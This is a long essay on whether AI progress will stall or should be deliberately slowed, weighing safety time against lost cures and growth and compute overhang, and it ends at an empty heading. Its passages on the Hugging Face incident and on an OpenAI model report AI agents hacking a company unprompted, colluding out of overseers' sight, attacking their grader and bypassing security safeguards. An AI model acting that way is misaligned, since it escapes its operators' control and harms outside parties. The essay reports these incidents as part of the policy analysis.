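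The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has changed its mind in the other direction. It is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. They also expected growth in training computing and research staff to slow. By August, the group's forecast timelines had shortened only slightly.

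METR's estimate from Anthropic then led to a much bigger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. By this they mean roughly an AI system that a company would choose alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

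The revision relies heavily on one company's uncertain estimate. If the true acceleration were 1.4-fold, as in METR's comparison across all developers, and AI caused 80% of it, AI would be speeding up progress only about 1.3-fold. This would still be evidence against an imminent stall, but much weaker evidence that AI will take over research within a year.

Patel warned in September that pretraining might run short of data, but announced a change of mind two months later in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Now Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. AI research may not follow the same path, since mathematicians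 can often check proofs by computer without running costly experiments.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published in November, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. He has argued for some years that AI progress needs more computing power and real-world data as well as more researchers, so adding many cheap automated researchers would not speed it up proportionally.

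None of these figures is the probability of a plateau. The AI Futures forecasts give a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The remaining probability includes arrival in 2028 or 2029 as well as a long stall. Erdil's median implies a 50% chance that full automation comes after 2040, but AI could improve every year until then and still not be able to do every job, so even on this forecast the chance of a plateau could be far below 50%.

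## What could be done with more time?

Since language models are unlikely to stop improving by themselves soon, slower progress would probably have to be a choice. The main argument for choosing it is that people need more time to protect themselves. The argument has four steps:

1. At some date, developers will be able to build models that could do enormous damage.
2. Protecting people from those models takes work, and the work takes time.
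3. Slower progress moves the date back.
4. The work continues in the meantime, so people finish more of it before the date arrives.

All four steps have to hold. For instance, a delay would achieve little if safety researchers lost their funding once the pressure eased, or if companies delayed one product but continued the research behind the dangerous ones.

### The first calls to slow down

In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, Grace (2022) complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who feared extinction from AI had spent years trying to design a safe superintelligence but had hardly considered slowing AI down. Grace thought a couple of extra years could be worth having, even if gaining them took huge efforts. Safety research would continue meanwhile, and each extra year would give the world's population eight billion person-years, of which only a tiny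 share would have to be useful. Countries that cannot reach an agreement today might do so later, and public opinion can change within weeks, as it did when covid was spreading in February 2020.

The last two reasons depend on luck, which can also turn out badly, since a government that wants to cooperate may lose power. Grace concluded that slowing AI down was probably a good idea and certainly worth thinking about.

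Three months later, the Future of Life Institute made a much more public call in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that more than 31,000 people have signed. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Governments would meanwhile set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, make developers liable for harm and prepare for economic disruption. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other AI research could continue and people could keep using systems already on the market.

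No leading laboratory announced a pause. Six months would also have been very little time for that list, since governments usually take longer to set up even one new regulator.

### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, had little misbehaviour to study because the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Amodei compares them to someone trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

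Researchers have plenty to study in current models. Amodei believes that if they spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

This is persuasive about alignment research but a little unfair to the letter, whose signatories did explain what they wanted the time for. Nobody needed better models to set up a regulator or hire auditors. Amodei (2026) raises a stronger objection in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form AI's dangers would take or how to test for them, so early laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main risks. A regulator founded in 2023 might have started with poor rules, but it would have had three years to hire staff and correct those rules.

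Two things had changed Amodei's mind by September 2026. The first was the speed of AI progress, which he said had increased drastically since roughly the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. In his view, AI could progress faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. METR's estimate for Anthropic supports his account, although the acceleration across all developers was much smaller.

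Many of the people who build these models share the concern. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Pachocki and Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that society may need the option to buy time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

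### The Hugging Face incident

The second thing that changed Amodei's mind was an attack by OpenAI's agents earlier in 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company, and the attack had nothing to do with their task.

Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but they communicated anyway and pursued goals that none could have achieved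 alone. Amodei adds that they tried to break into the system that graded their performance, and that some sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei is more worried about a future group of agents that is just as badly aligned but more capable. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one person's forecast, and a single incident can't show how soon agents could do this. But agents have already misbehaved, and Amodei reports similar, less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic.

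A plateau would not have prevented the attack, because the agents were already capable enough to carry it out. If models stopped improving now, agents with the same faults would still be in use, but their ability to do harm would grow much more slowly while researchers worked out what had gone wrong.

### What the time would be for

Some protective work is limited by how fast people and institutions can act, so extra months help it directly. Other work needs stronger models than researchers have today. AI could also do some of the work itself, which would make each extra month more productive. The table sorts the main kinds of work by these differences. Interpretability research, in the second row, studies what happens inside a model.

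| Work | What takes the time | Does it need better models? | What AI could speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Finding ideas and running experiments | Partly; some faults may appear only in stronger models | Most of it, if people can check the results |
| Interpretability research | Working out explanations and testing them | Not at first; nobody fully understands today's models | Most of it, with the same condition |
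| Security | Installing fixes and replacing old systems | No | Finding flaws and writing fixes |
| Safety tests | Designing tests and observing long tasks | Partly; evaluators must eventually test the new model itself | Writing test tasks and reading the results |
| Law | Consultation, votes and court cases | No, but better models show lawmakers what to regulate | Drafting and analysis |
| Retraining workers | Courses and practical experience | No, but it is hard to know which jobs stronger models will affect | Teaching |
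| Public deliberation | Getting people's attention, debating and holding elections | No | Very little |

Lawmaking takes time. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from an amusing toy to something that reshapes the economy. The EU had the same problem with its AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, so lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft that had not been designed for them.

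Slower AI progress would allow more time to set up training programmes and for workers to complete them. A worker who loses a job to AI next year can't use a programme that won't open for three years. The training itself can also take years. An electrician's apprenticeship in the United States usually takes four or five, and although an AI tutor might help with the theory, apprentices still have to spend thousands of hours working on real buildings.

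Faster AI progress has mixed effects on security. An AI model may find a flaw and write the fix within an hour, but a hospital may need months to install that fix safely on equipment it can't switch off. Better models help find and correct flaws, but they also help attackers, so faster progress can leave hospitals with more known flaws and no more time to fix them.

Alignment and interpretability have the most to gain from AI's help. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, considers human alignment researchers too scarce and too slow. He therefore wants AI to do much of this research, but argues that the time available would matter even if AI did all of it. People may not want to rely on a badly aligned model's advice about how to align the next one, and checking that advice takes human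 time.

### A two-year delay in numbers

The following numbers are invented. Suppose developers could build a dangerous model in three years, and making it safe would take 50 units of safety work. Researchers complete 10 units a year, so when the model arrives they will have finished 30 units, leaving 20 undone. If the world delays the model by two years and researchers keep the same pace, they will finish the remaining 20 before it arrives.

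| What happens to the safety work | Finished when the model arrives | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 30 units | 20 units |
| Two-year delay, and work continues at 10 units a year | 50 units | None |
| Two-year delay, but work falls to 2 units a year once the pressure is off | 34 units | 16 units |
| Two-year delay, but the last 20 units need models that the delay prevents | 30 units | 20 units |

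In the second row, the delay closes the gap. The third row could describe a slowdown in which companies cut their safety teams to save money, or a plateau that convinced everyone the danger had passed. Badly written rules could also have this effect. Many methods make models both safer and more useful, as training from human feedback did, so a ban on improving models could stop some safety research too. Carlsmith warns that the strictest kinds of shutdown can exclude the research they are meant to make time for.

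The shortfall in the fourth row is harder to fix, because even a ten-year delay would leave 20 units missing. Pacing might help where a pause would not, because each step would give researchers a somewhat stronger model to study. This works if the faults appear in models that are not yet dangerous. If some faults appear only in the dangerous model, researchers would have to study that model under very tight security, however long the delay beforehand.

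Suppose AI doubled the speed of both safety research and model development, starting today. The dangerous model would arrive in a year and a half, and researchers would have finished 30 units by then, leaving the same gap of 20. But legislators and apprentices would have half as much time. Faster AI research could therefore leave alignment no worse off while badly setting back any work that takes a fixed amount of time. If the world instead delayed the model and used AI to speed up only the safety work, to 40 units a year, researchers could finish the missing 20 in six months.

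Amodei's argument comes closest to the second row, because he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from the models they already have. The Hugging Face investigation gives this some support. Three people spent six days on site and learned a good deal about how real agents had gone wrong, and they would probably have learned more with more time and access. But the investigation doesn't show what share of the total work researchers could do with current models.

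### How long would be enough?

People who favour a slowdown disagree about how long it should last. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI.

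Amodei and Lifland differ partly in their goals. Amodei expects that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but that could still leave more risk than Lifland would accept. Amodei also wrote in November that people can make the risks very small with the right choices, so he and Lifland also disagree about how hard the problem is.

Carlsmith suggests continuing to wait only as long as each further year lowers the risk from AI by enough to outweigh the harms of delay, including other dangers that safe superintelligence might have removed. He estimates that a reduction of between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year would be enough, and expects researchers to manage this for at least a few years because they would do the easiest useful work first. On this view, how fast the risk falls matters more than how large it is. There would be good reason to wait for research that cut a 10% risk by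 two percentage points a year, but none if the risk were 50% and research could not reduce it.

To be useful, a delay also has to postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project modelled what would happen if a company postponed one pretraining run by six weeks but continued its other research. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrived only two or three days later, although the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Delaying one activity by weeks may give safety researchers almost no extra time if developers continue their other work.

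The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks slowing down is the wrong remedy. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he imagines someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver doesn't know where the edge is, so slowing from 90 to 50 km/h is not enough, and the only sensible choice is to stop.

The comparison is fair if dangerous models arrive without warning. If tests and smaller incidents give some warning, speed matters a great deal, because a slower driver can stop in a shorter distance. The Hugging Face attack was a warning of this kind, but nobody can promise that the next one will do as little damage.

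### Has time been wasted before?

Sceptics can reply that people have had time before and used it poorly. Until OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran small experiments. Some critics of a pause think little came of this work. More than three and a half years have passed since the 2023 letter, about seven times the minimum pause its signatories asked for, yet in June 2026 Amodei was still calling for mandatory testing and audits of frontier models.

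Amodei's answer, that earlier researchers lacked the right models, is convincing for the years before GPT-3, but someone could give the same answer at any date. By 2029, people may say that researchers in 2026 lacked the right models too. In 2022, Grace discussed a related argument that if safety research works better on more advanced AI, and people can slow progress only by a limited amount, it may be best to save the slowdown for later. Grace was unsure whether the argument was right and knew of no decisive analysis.

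Saving the slowdown for later has become a riskier plan since then, because whoever waits must recognise the right moment and still be able to stop. CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for alignment research (*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*). CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Very little of the work in the table above could be done in a month, even with excellent AI assistants.

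A better answer to the sceptics is that developers never set aside the years since 2023 for safety. They were competing throughout, and they seldom delayed the next model when safety work was late. Carlsmith would prefer repeated checks to one long pause. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before moving to each new level of capability, and the standard could change as people learned more. A company would have a strong reason to finish its safety work, because it couldn't move on to its next model otherwise. It would also have a reason to argue for an easy standard, so outsiders would have to judge whether it had passed.

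Companies can already do this on a small scale. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model in September 2026 to strengthen its safeguards. The delay was short and applied only to the launch, but OpenAI's staff knew what work they had to finish before it ended.

The earlier years were not a complete waste either, since they produced laws, methods and evidence that the people who signed the letter in 2023 did not have. California, New York and Illinois passed laws that require leading developers to disclose more about their safety practices. Evaluators have learned how to investigate a company from the inside, and researchers now have records of real agents misbehaving.

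## What would be lost if progress stalled?

A stall would give safety researchers more time, but it would also delay any benefits of stronger models. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. About 63 million people died in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Births and deaths*. If Amodei is right about the cures, a delay of even a few years would mean that many people die of diseases AI could have cured.

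### Cures, discoveries and protection

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that better models can do things weaker ones can't. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematical results only after their pretraining loss had fallen well below GPT-4's. If models had stopped improving in 2024, mathematicians would still be working on the problems behind those results without the later models' help.

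In 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a deadly lung-scarring disease. Insilico Medicine had used AI to choose the drug's target in the body and to design the molecule. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while patients on a placebo lost 20. Only 71 people took part, so a larger trial needs to confirm the result. The trial suggests that AI can help find promising drugs, but Insilico used specialised software, so the trial provides little evidence about what a better language model would add.

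Patients have to take a new drug for months or years before anyone knows whether it works. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes one of the most detailed cases for moving fast in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), but for this reason he doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would quickly lower death rates. If he is right, the largest medical benefits would depend on superintelligence, which also carries the largest risk.

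Bostrom adds that a safe superintelligence could help countries avoid wars and defend themselves against new biological weapons. Nobody can test this yet, and stronger models would also help attackers.

### Growth and poverty

Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and neither electricity nor computers changed that rate for long. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises how Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, explains this. Most products depend on a chain of tasks, and the tasks that machines can't do well hold back the rest. In one of Jones's illustrations, cognitive labour makes up half of the economy's inputs, and replacing all of it with AI would raise output by 19%, or about nine years of ordinary growth.

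Software alone would add much less. It makes up about 2% of the economy, so Jones (2026) calculates in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that unlimited free software would make Americans only about 2% richer.

Projections vary enormously. The main scenario in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) has automation continuing much as it has in the past, which would make output about 4% higher by 2040, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects at least 30%, because automation would come sooner. They disagree mostly about how long the weak links would last. We would lose little from a plateau if the weak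 links lasted for decades, but a great deal if AI and robots could soon take over nearly all of them.

Poor countries have the most to gain from growth, but the best evidence that AI helps people there comes from models that are now old. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, secondary school students spent six weeks in after-school sessions with a chatbot built on GPT-4. Their test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large effect for such a short programme. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, clinicians who had GPT-4o checking their work made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits but found no clear difference in how many patients felt better afterwards.

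### A break-even for people now alive

Suppose that advanced AI would end nearly all deaths if it worked and would kill everyone if it failed. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* puts deaths in 2025 at 7.67 per 1,000 people, or about 0.77%. If AI came a year later, that share of people would die before it could save them. For people now alive, the delay is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.77 percentage points.

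The answer moves a good deal when the assumptions change. Each row below changes one of them.

| Assumption | Reduction in risk that a year's delay must bring |
|---|---|
| AI would end nearly all deaths | 0.77 points |
| AI would prevent only half of deaths | 0.38 points |
| AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, so only 80% of the people who die waiting would have lived | 0.62 points |
| AI would cure diseases but not ageing: each person saved gains 10 years, while a catastrophe costs each person 40 | 0.19 points |
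| Other dangers that AI would remove have a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year | 0.87 points |

Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on the starting risk. If advanced AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, a year's delay would have to remove about 7% of that risk to break even, but if the chance were 1%, it would have to remove about three-quarters. Two people who agree about the value of safety research can therefore disagree about delay because one thinks AI is more dangerous.

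Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on a person's age. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year, so even a small gain in safety would justify a one-year wait for them. Someone with a 10% chance, which is common for people in their late eighties, would need a gain of about 10 percentage points.

The break-even applies to a plateau as well as to a pause, but nobody could end a plateau when its benefits ran out. At the present rate, more than 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year plateau. Safety work might be valuable in the early years but might add very little later.

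### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In his simplest model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence now or never. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it, and that with it, if they survive the launch, they stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer expected life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, that limit would fall to 33%.

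A more realistic version allows people to wait while safety work lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times, among others:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
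| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are justified when safety progress is moderately fast or the starting risk is extremely high. Waiting is usually pointless if safety progress is very slow, and it doesn't need to last long if progress is very fast.

In this version, the best moment to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

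- m₀ is the share of people who die each year before superintelligence.
- m₁ is the share who die each year afterwards.
- k is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year.

Bostrom sets m₀, the yearly death rate, at 2.5%, because people who die at that constant rate live another 40 years on average. But this is more than three times the present death rate, since most people alive today are young or middle-aged. The model therefore greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, replacing 2.5% with 0.77% lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years. That is slightly too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but the correction is still large.

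Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year. If people care 3% less about each further year into the future, waiting 29 years is better than launching superintelligence at once. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching at once is again the best choice.

Bostrom then supposes that safety research would go fastest once researchers could study the finished system. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause in most versions of this model lasts between about four months and a little over a year, and comes after developers can build superintelligence but before they fully deploy it. Reaching that point sooner than expected is often best. On these assumptions, a plateau now would be badly timed because it would delay the system researchers most need to study. Amodei, by contrast, thinks current models already give them plenty to learn from.

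Häggström, who has argued for stopping, finds Bostrom's conclusions reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that most people would refuse even a small chance of extinction in exchange for a very long life, and that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. That is a reasonable demand for such a large gamble, although a majority that chose to wait would also be deciding for dying people who would rather take the risk.

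### Future generations

In his paper, Bostrom deliberately takes a person-affecting view, which leaves out people who don't exist yet. Including them changes the answer completely, as he showed more than twenty years earlier.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers how many people could live if humanity spread to other stars. By one estimate, each second of delay loses the chance of about 10²⁹ lives, counting simulated people. Even so, Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future could last a billion years, 1% of it would be 10 million years.

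This conclusion rests on total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total wellbeing and that a life that never begins is a loss. On that view, with a future of a billion years, a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by one part in a billion. If only people now alive count, the reduction must be more than seven million times as large.

The two papers are consistent. The 2003 essay already says that someone who cares mainly about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, because those people have to live long enough to benefit.

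Even a total utilitarian would not wait forever, since wars, pandemics or other new technologies might destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these dangers against the risk from AI and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could easily be rational. The calculation is very speculative, but it shows why protection from other dangers matters more to a total utilitarian than earlier cures or higher incomes.

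Many people's views fall somewhere between these two. Someone who gives even a little weight to future generations will usually favour a longer delay than the break-even point for people alive today, because there could be so many future people.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for higher incomes. In the first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. As people get richer, they have more to lose, so they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, which is the ratio of the 10% growth rate to the 1% risk.

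How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as they get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, they should use it for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but brings a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, as economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with incomes 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all.

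The second model has a single risk at the start, and the table gives the highest risk worth accepting. The first column measures how quickly extra money loses its value.

| Loss of value | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (slow) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 (fast) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, infinite income justifies hardly more risk than 10% growth does, because extra money can't raise wellbeing above a certain level. Longer lives justify much more risk, because a person can enjoy a second century of life as much as the first. The economic case against a plateau is therefore strongest if better AI would extend people's lives, and quite weak if it would mainly make rich countries richer. Poor people still have more to gain from extra income, and Jones notes that they would accept more risk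 to get it.

Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Most people would probably consider the risk of extinction worse, and so accept less risk than the table allows.

Spending on safety could also reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on it is justified in most of the cases considered, even without counting future generations. If that spending worked, a shorter delay could achieve the same total reduction in risk.

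### Are existing models good enough?

Less would be lost in a plateau if current models could already provide most of the benefits. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, compares them to the Boeing 747. In the 1960s many people expected airliners to keep getting faster, and Boeing's main project was a supersonic airliner. But supersonic flight was too loud and expensive to justify, even though it halved the time of an Atlantic crossing. Sixty years later, most airliners still look much like the 747.

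Raffel suspects language models may go the same way. Training costs are rising about fivefold a year, but many users only want a recipe or a small code fix. In one case, Anthropic's Fable model built a whole system for running an app and taking screenshots, then fixed the bug by changing two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done this better.

Raffel would rather see developers make good-enough models smaller and cheaper. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, developers could match today's performance with an eighth of the computing in two years, and many more people could afford to use such models. Efficiency could keep improving during a plateau, since a cheaper model with the same abilities does not advance the frontier.

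The trials in Nigeria and Kenya support Raffel's view. They used models that newer ones have since surpassed, yet most schools and clinics still don't use anything similar. OpenAI and Penda Health also found that clinicians needed training and encouragement before the tool helped much. Jones points out that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, so existing AI could keep bringing benefits for a long time without further improvement.

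However, Raffel's argument works best for tasks that models already do well. Making today's model cheaper won't help cure a disease that the model can't already help to cure, and a user's satisfaction with a recipe doesn't show how valuable a better research assistant would be. The 747 comparison also has a weakness, because a faster aeroplane still only carries passengers, while a more capable model may be able to do work that was impossible before.

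Good-enough models would also continue to pose dangers. Raffel mentions an AI worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, whose makers apparently used a mediocre model with sophisticated software around it. Jones warns that harm may come sooner than the economic benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one weak link, while growth requires improving nearly all of them.

### If the expected progress never came

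Investors have already paid for some of the progress they expect. If it became clear that models had stopped improving, shares in AI companies and chipmakers would probably fall sharply. Builders and engineers working on data centres would lose their jobs.

The end of the internet boom gives some idea of how large the losses could be. The Nasdaq share index fell by almost 80% between March 2000 and October 2002, and US unemployment rose from about 4% to 6.3% by mid-2003. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a similar crash would cost American households about $20 trillion and foreign investors about $15 trillion.

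A plateau need not cause a crash that large. AI companies already have substantial revenue, and their customers could keep using existing models. A company that no longer expected to gain from bigger training runs could stop paying for them. But its rivals would catch up, and prices would fall as customers switched to cheaper models of the same quality. Users would benefit, but the companies might struggle to repay their debts.

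A plateau would let some workers keep their jobs for longer, but if it caused a recession, other people could lose theirs, including many whose work has nothing to do with AI. Bostrom lists recession and general pessimism among the ways a deliberate pause could go wrong. If governments announced a slowdown in advance, investors and companies would at least have some time to adjust.

Even a serious recession could be worth accepting for the sake of safety. Jones calculates that an American should be willing to pay about $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death. On that valuation, a recession that cost 2% of a year's GDP would be worth accepting if it came with a reduction of 0.02 percentage points in the risk of extinction. That 2% is an average, and most people would lose little while some would lose their jobs or homes.

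## Could a stall make later progress more dangerous?

Slower progress could make AI more dangerous later if a sudden jump followed it, if developers turned to less safe methods in the meantime, or if people stopped preparing for stronger models. The most common objection to a pause is that a jump would follow, and how likely that is depends on what builds up during the pause.

### How an overhang builds up

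Suppose governments stop developers from training more capable models for two years. Chipmakers keep producing more and better chips, and researchers keep finding better ways to train. When governments lift the ban, developers use all the new chips and methods at once, and models improve as much in a few months as they otherwise would have in years. This store of unused hardware or methods is called an overhang.

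A jump in ability could be worse for safety than steady progress. Safety researchers would have less time to work with the most advanced models, and society would have less time to get used to one level of ability before the next arrived (Heninger, 2023, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*).

Outsiders can roughly count chips and data centres, so they can estimate how much hardware is available. Methods are harder to see because researchers can test many ideas on small models, and perhaps nobody outside a company knows how many it has saved up.

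Suppose that hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of newly sold AI chips recently has, and that better methods make each unit of computing three times as productive each year. Effective computing, which combines the two, is the amount of computing a developer would need to get the same result with the old methods.

| Waiting at the end of the ban | After one year | After two years |
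|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 2.5 times as much | 6.25 times as much |
| Methods | 3 times as productive | 9 times as productive |
| Effective computing | 7.5 times as much | about 56 times as much |

Effective computing would have grown 56-fold in those two years without a ban, so a ban would add no progress, but it would make all of that growth usable on the same day. If developers took six months to catch up, they would fit two and a half years of growth into half a year, five times the usual pace.

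The size of the overhang also depends on the rule. If governments limited only the computing in each training run, developers could immediately use better methods on runs of the permitted size. Models would keep improving under the limit, and only the 6.25-fold increase in hardware would be left to exploit when it ended. A stricter ban on any model more capable than existing ones would gain more time but leave the full 56-fold increase.

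Companies have already tried much smaller delays. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model until at least January. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Lifland's figures imply that a company that delayed pretraining by six weeks but continued its other research would make up more than 90% of the lost time.

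### Would the chips be there?

A large stock of hardware suitable for AI did exist in 2022. When ChatGPT came out, chipmakers were already producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch their factories to AI chips. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Nobody had paused AI before this boom, but it shows how fast a new method can spread when the hardware is ready.

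Little hardware is idle now. By May 2026, demand was so high that rents were rising even for four-year-old chips. After a pause, most of the new chips would probably be serving customers, and a company that wanted them for a huge training run would have to give up revenue.

A pause could also reduce the number of chips that companies order. Heninger points out that AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for some specialised ones. Investors and students might also leave the field if they expected a long ban, and people would return more slowly than money. If a pause slowed hardware growth to 1.5-fold a year and improvement in methods to twofold, effective computing would grow 9-fold in two years instead of 56-fold.

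A reader of AI Impacts' blog objected that computing may be the main limit on AI, and that it will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier models. The objection is less convincing now that AI accounts for so much of the demand for computing. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's memory chips this year. But people could still use existing models under a ban on training, and much of the investment in computing might therefore continue.

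Lost investment is a weaker reply to the overhang argument when the pause is short. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and that Meta's Hyperion data centre will take four to five. Much of the hardware that companies had already ordered would therefore arrive during a two-year pause, even if new orders stopped. After a much longer pause without new orders, developers would have to wait years for factories and data centres.

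Governments could avoid the jump by raising the limit gradually. If they let effective computing grow 7.5-fold a year after the two-year ban, progress would resume at its old pace, and the best models would stay two years behind where they would have been without the ban. If governments allowed 15-fold growth a year, developers would need almost six years to catch up. Regulators can't stop people from finding better methods, so they would have to lower the permitted amount of computing as methods improved. The plan would fail if a new government suddenly abolished the limit or developers found a way around it.

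### What happened with other technologies

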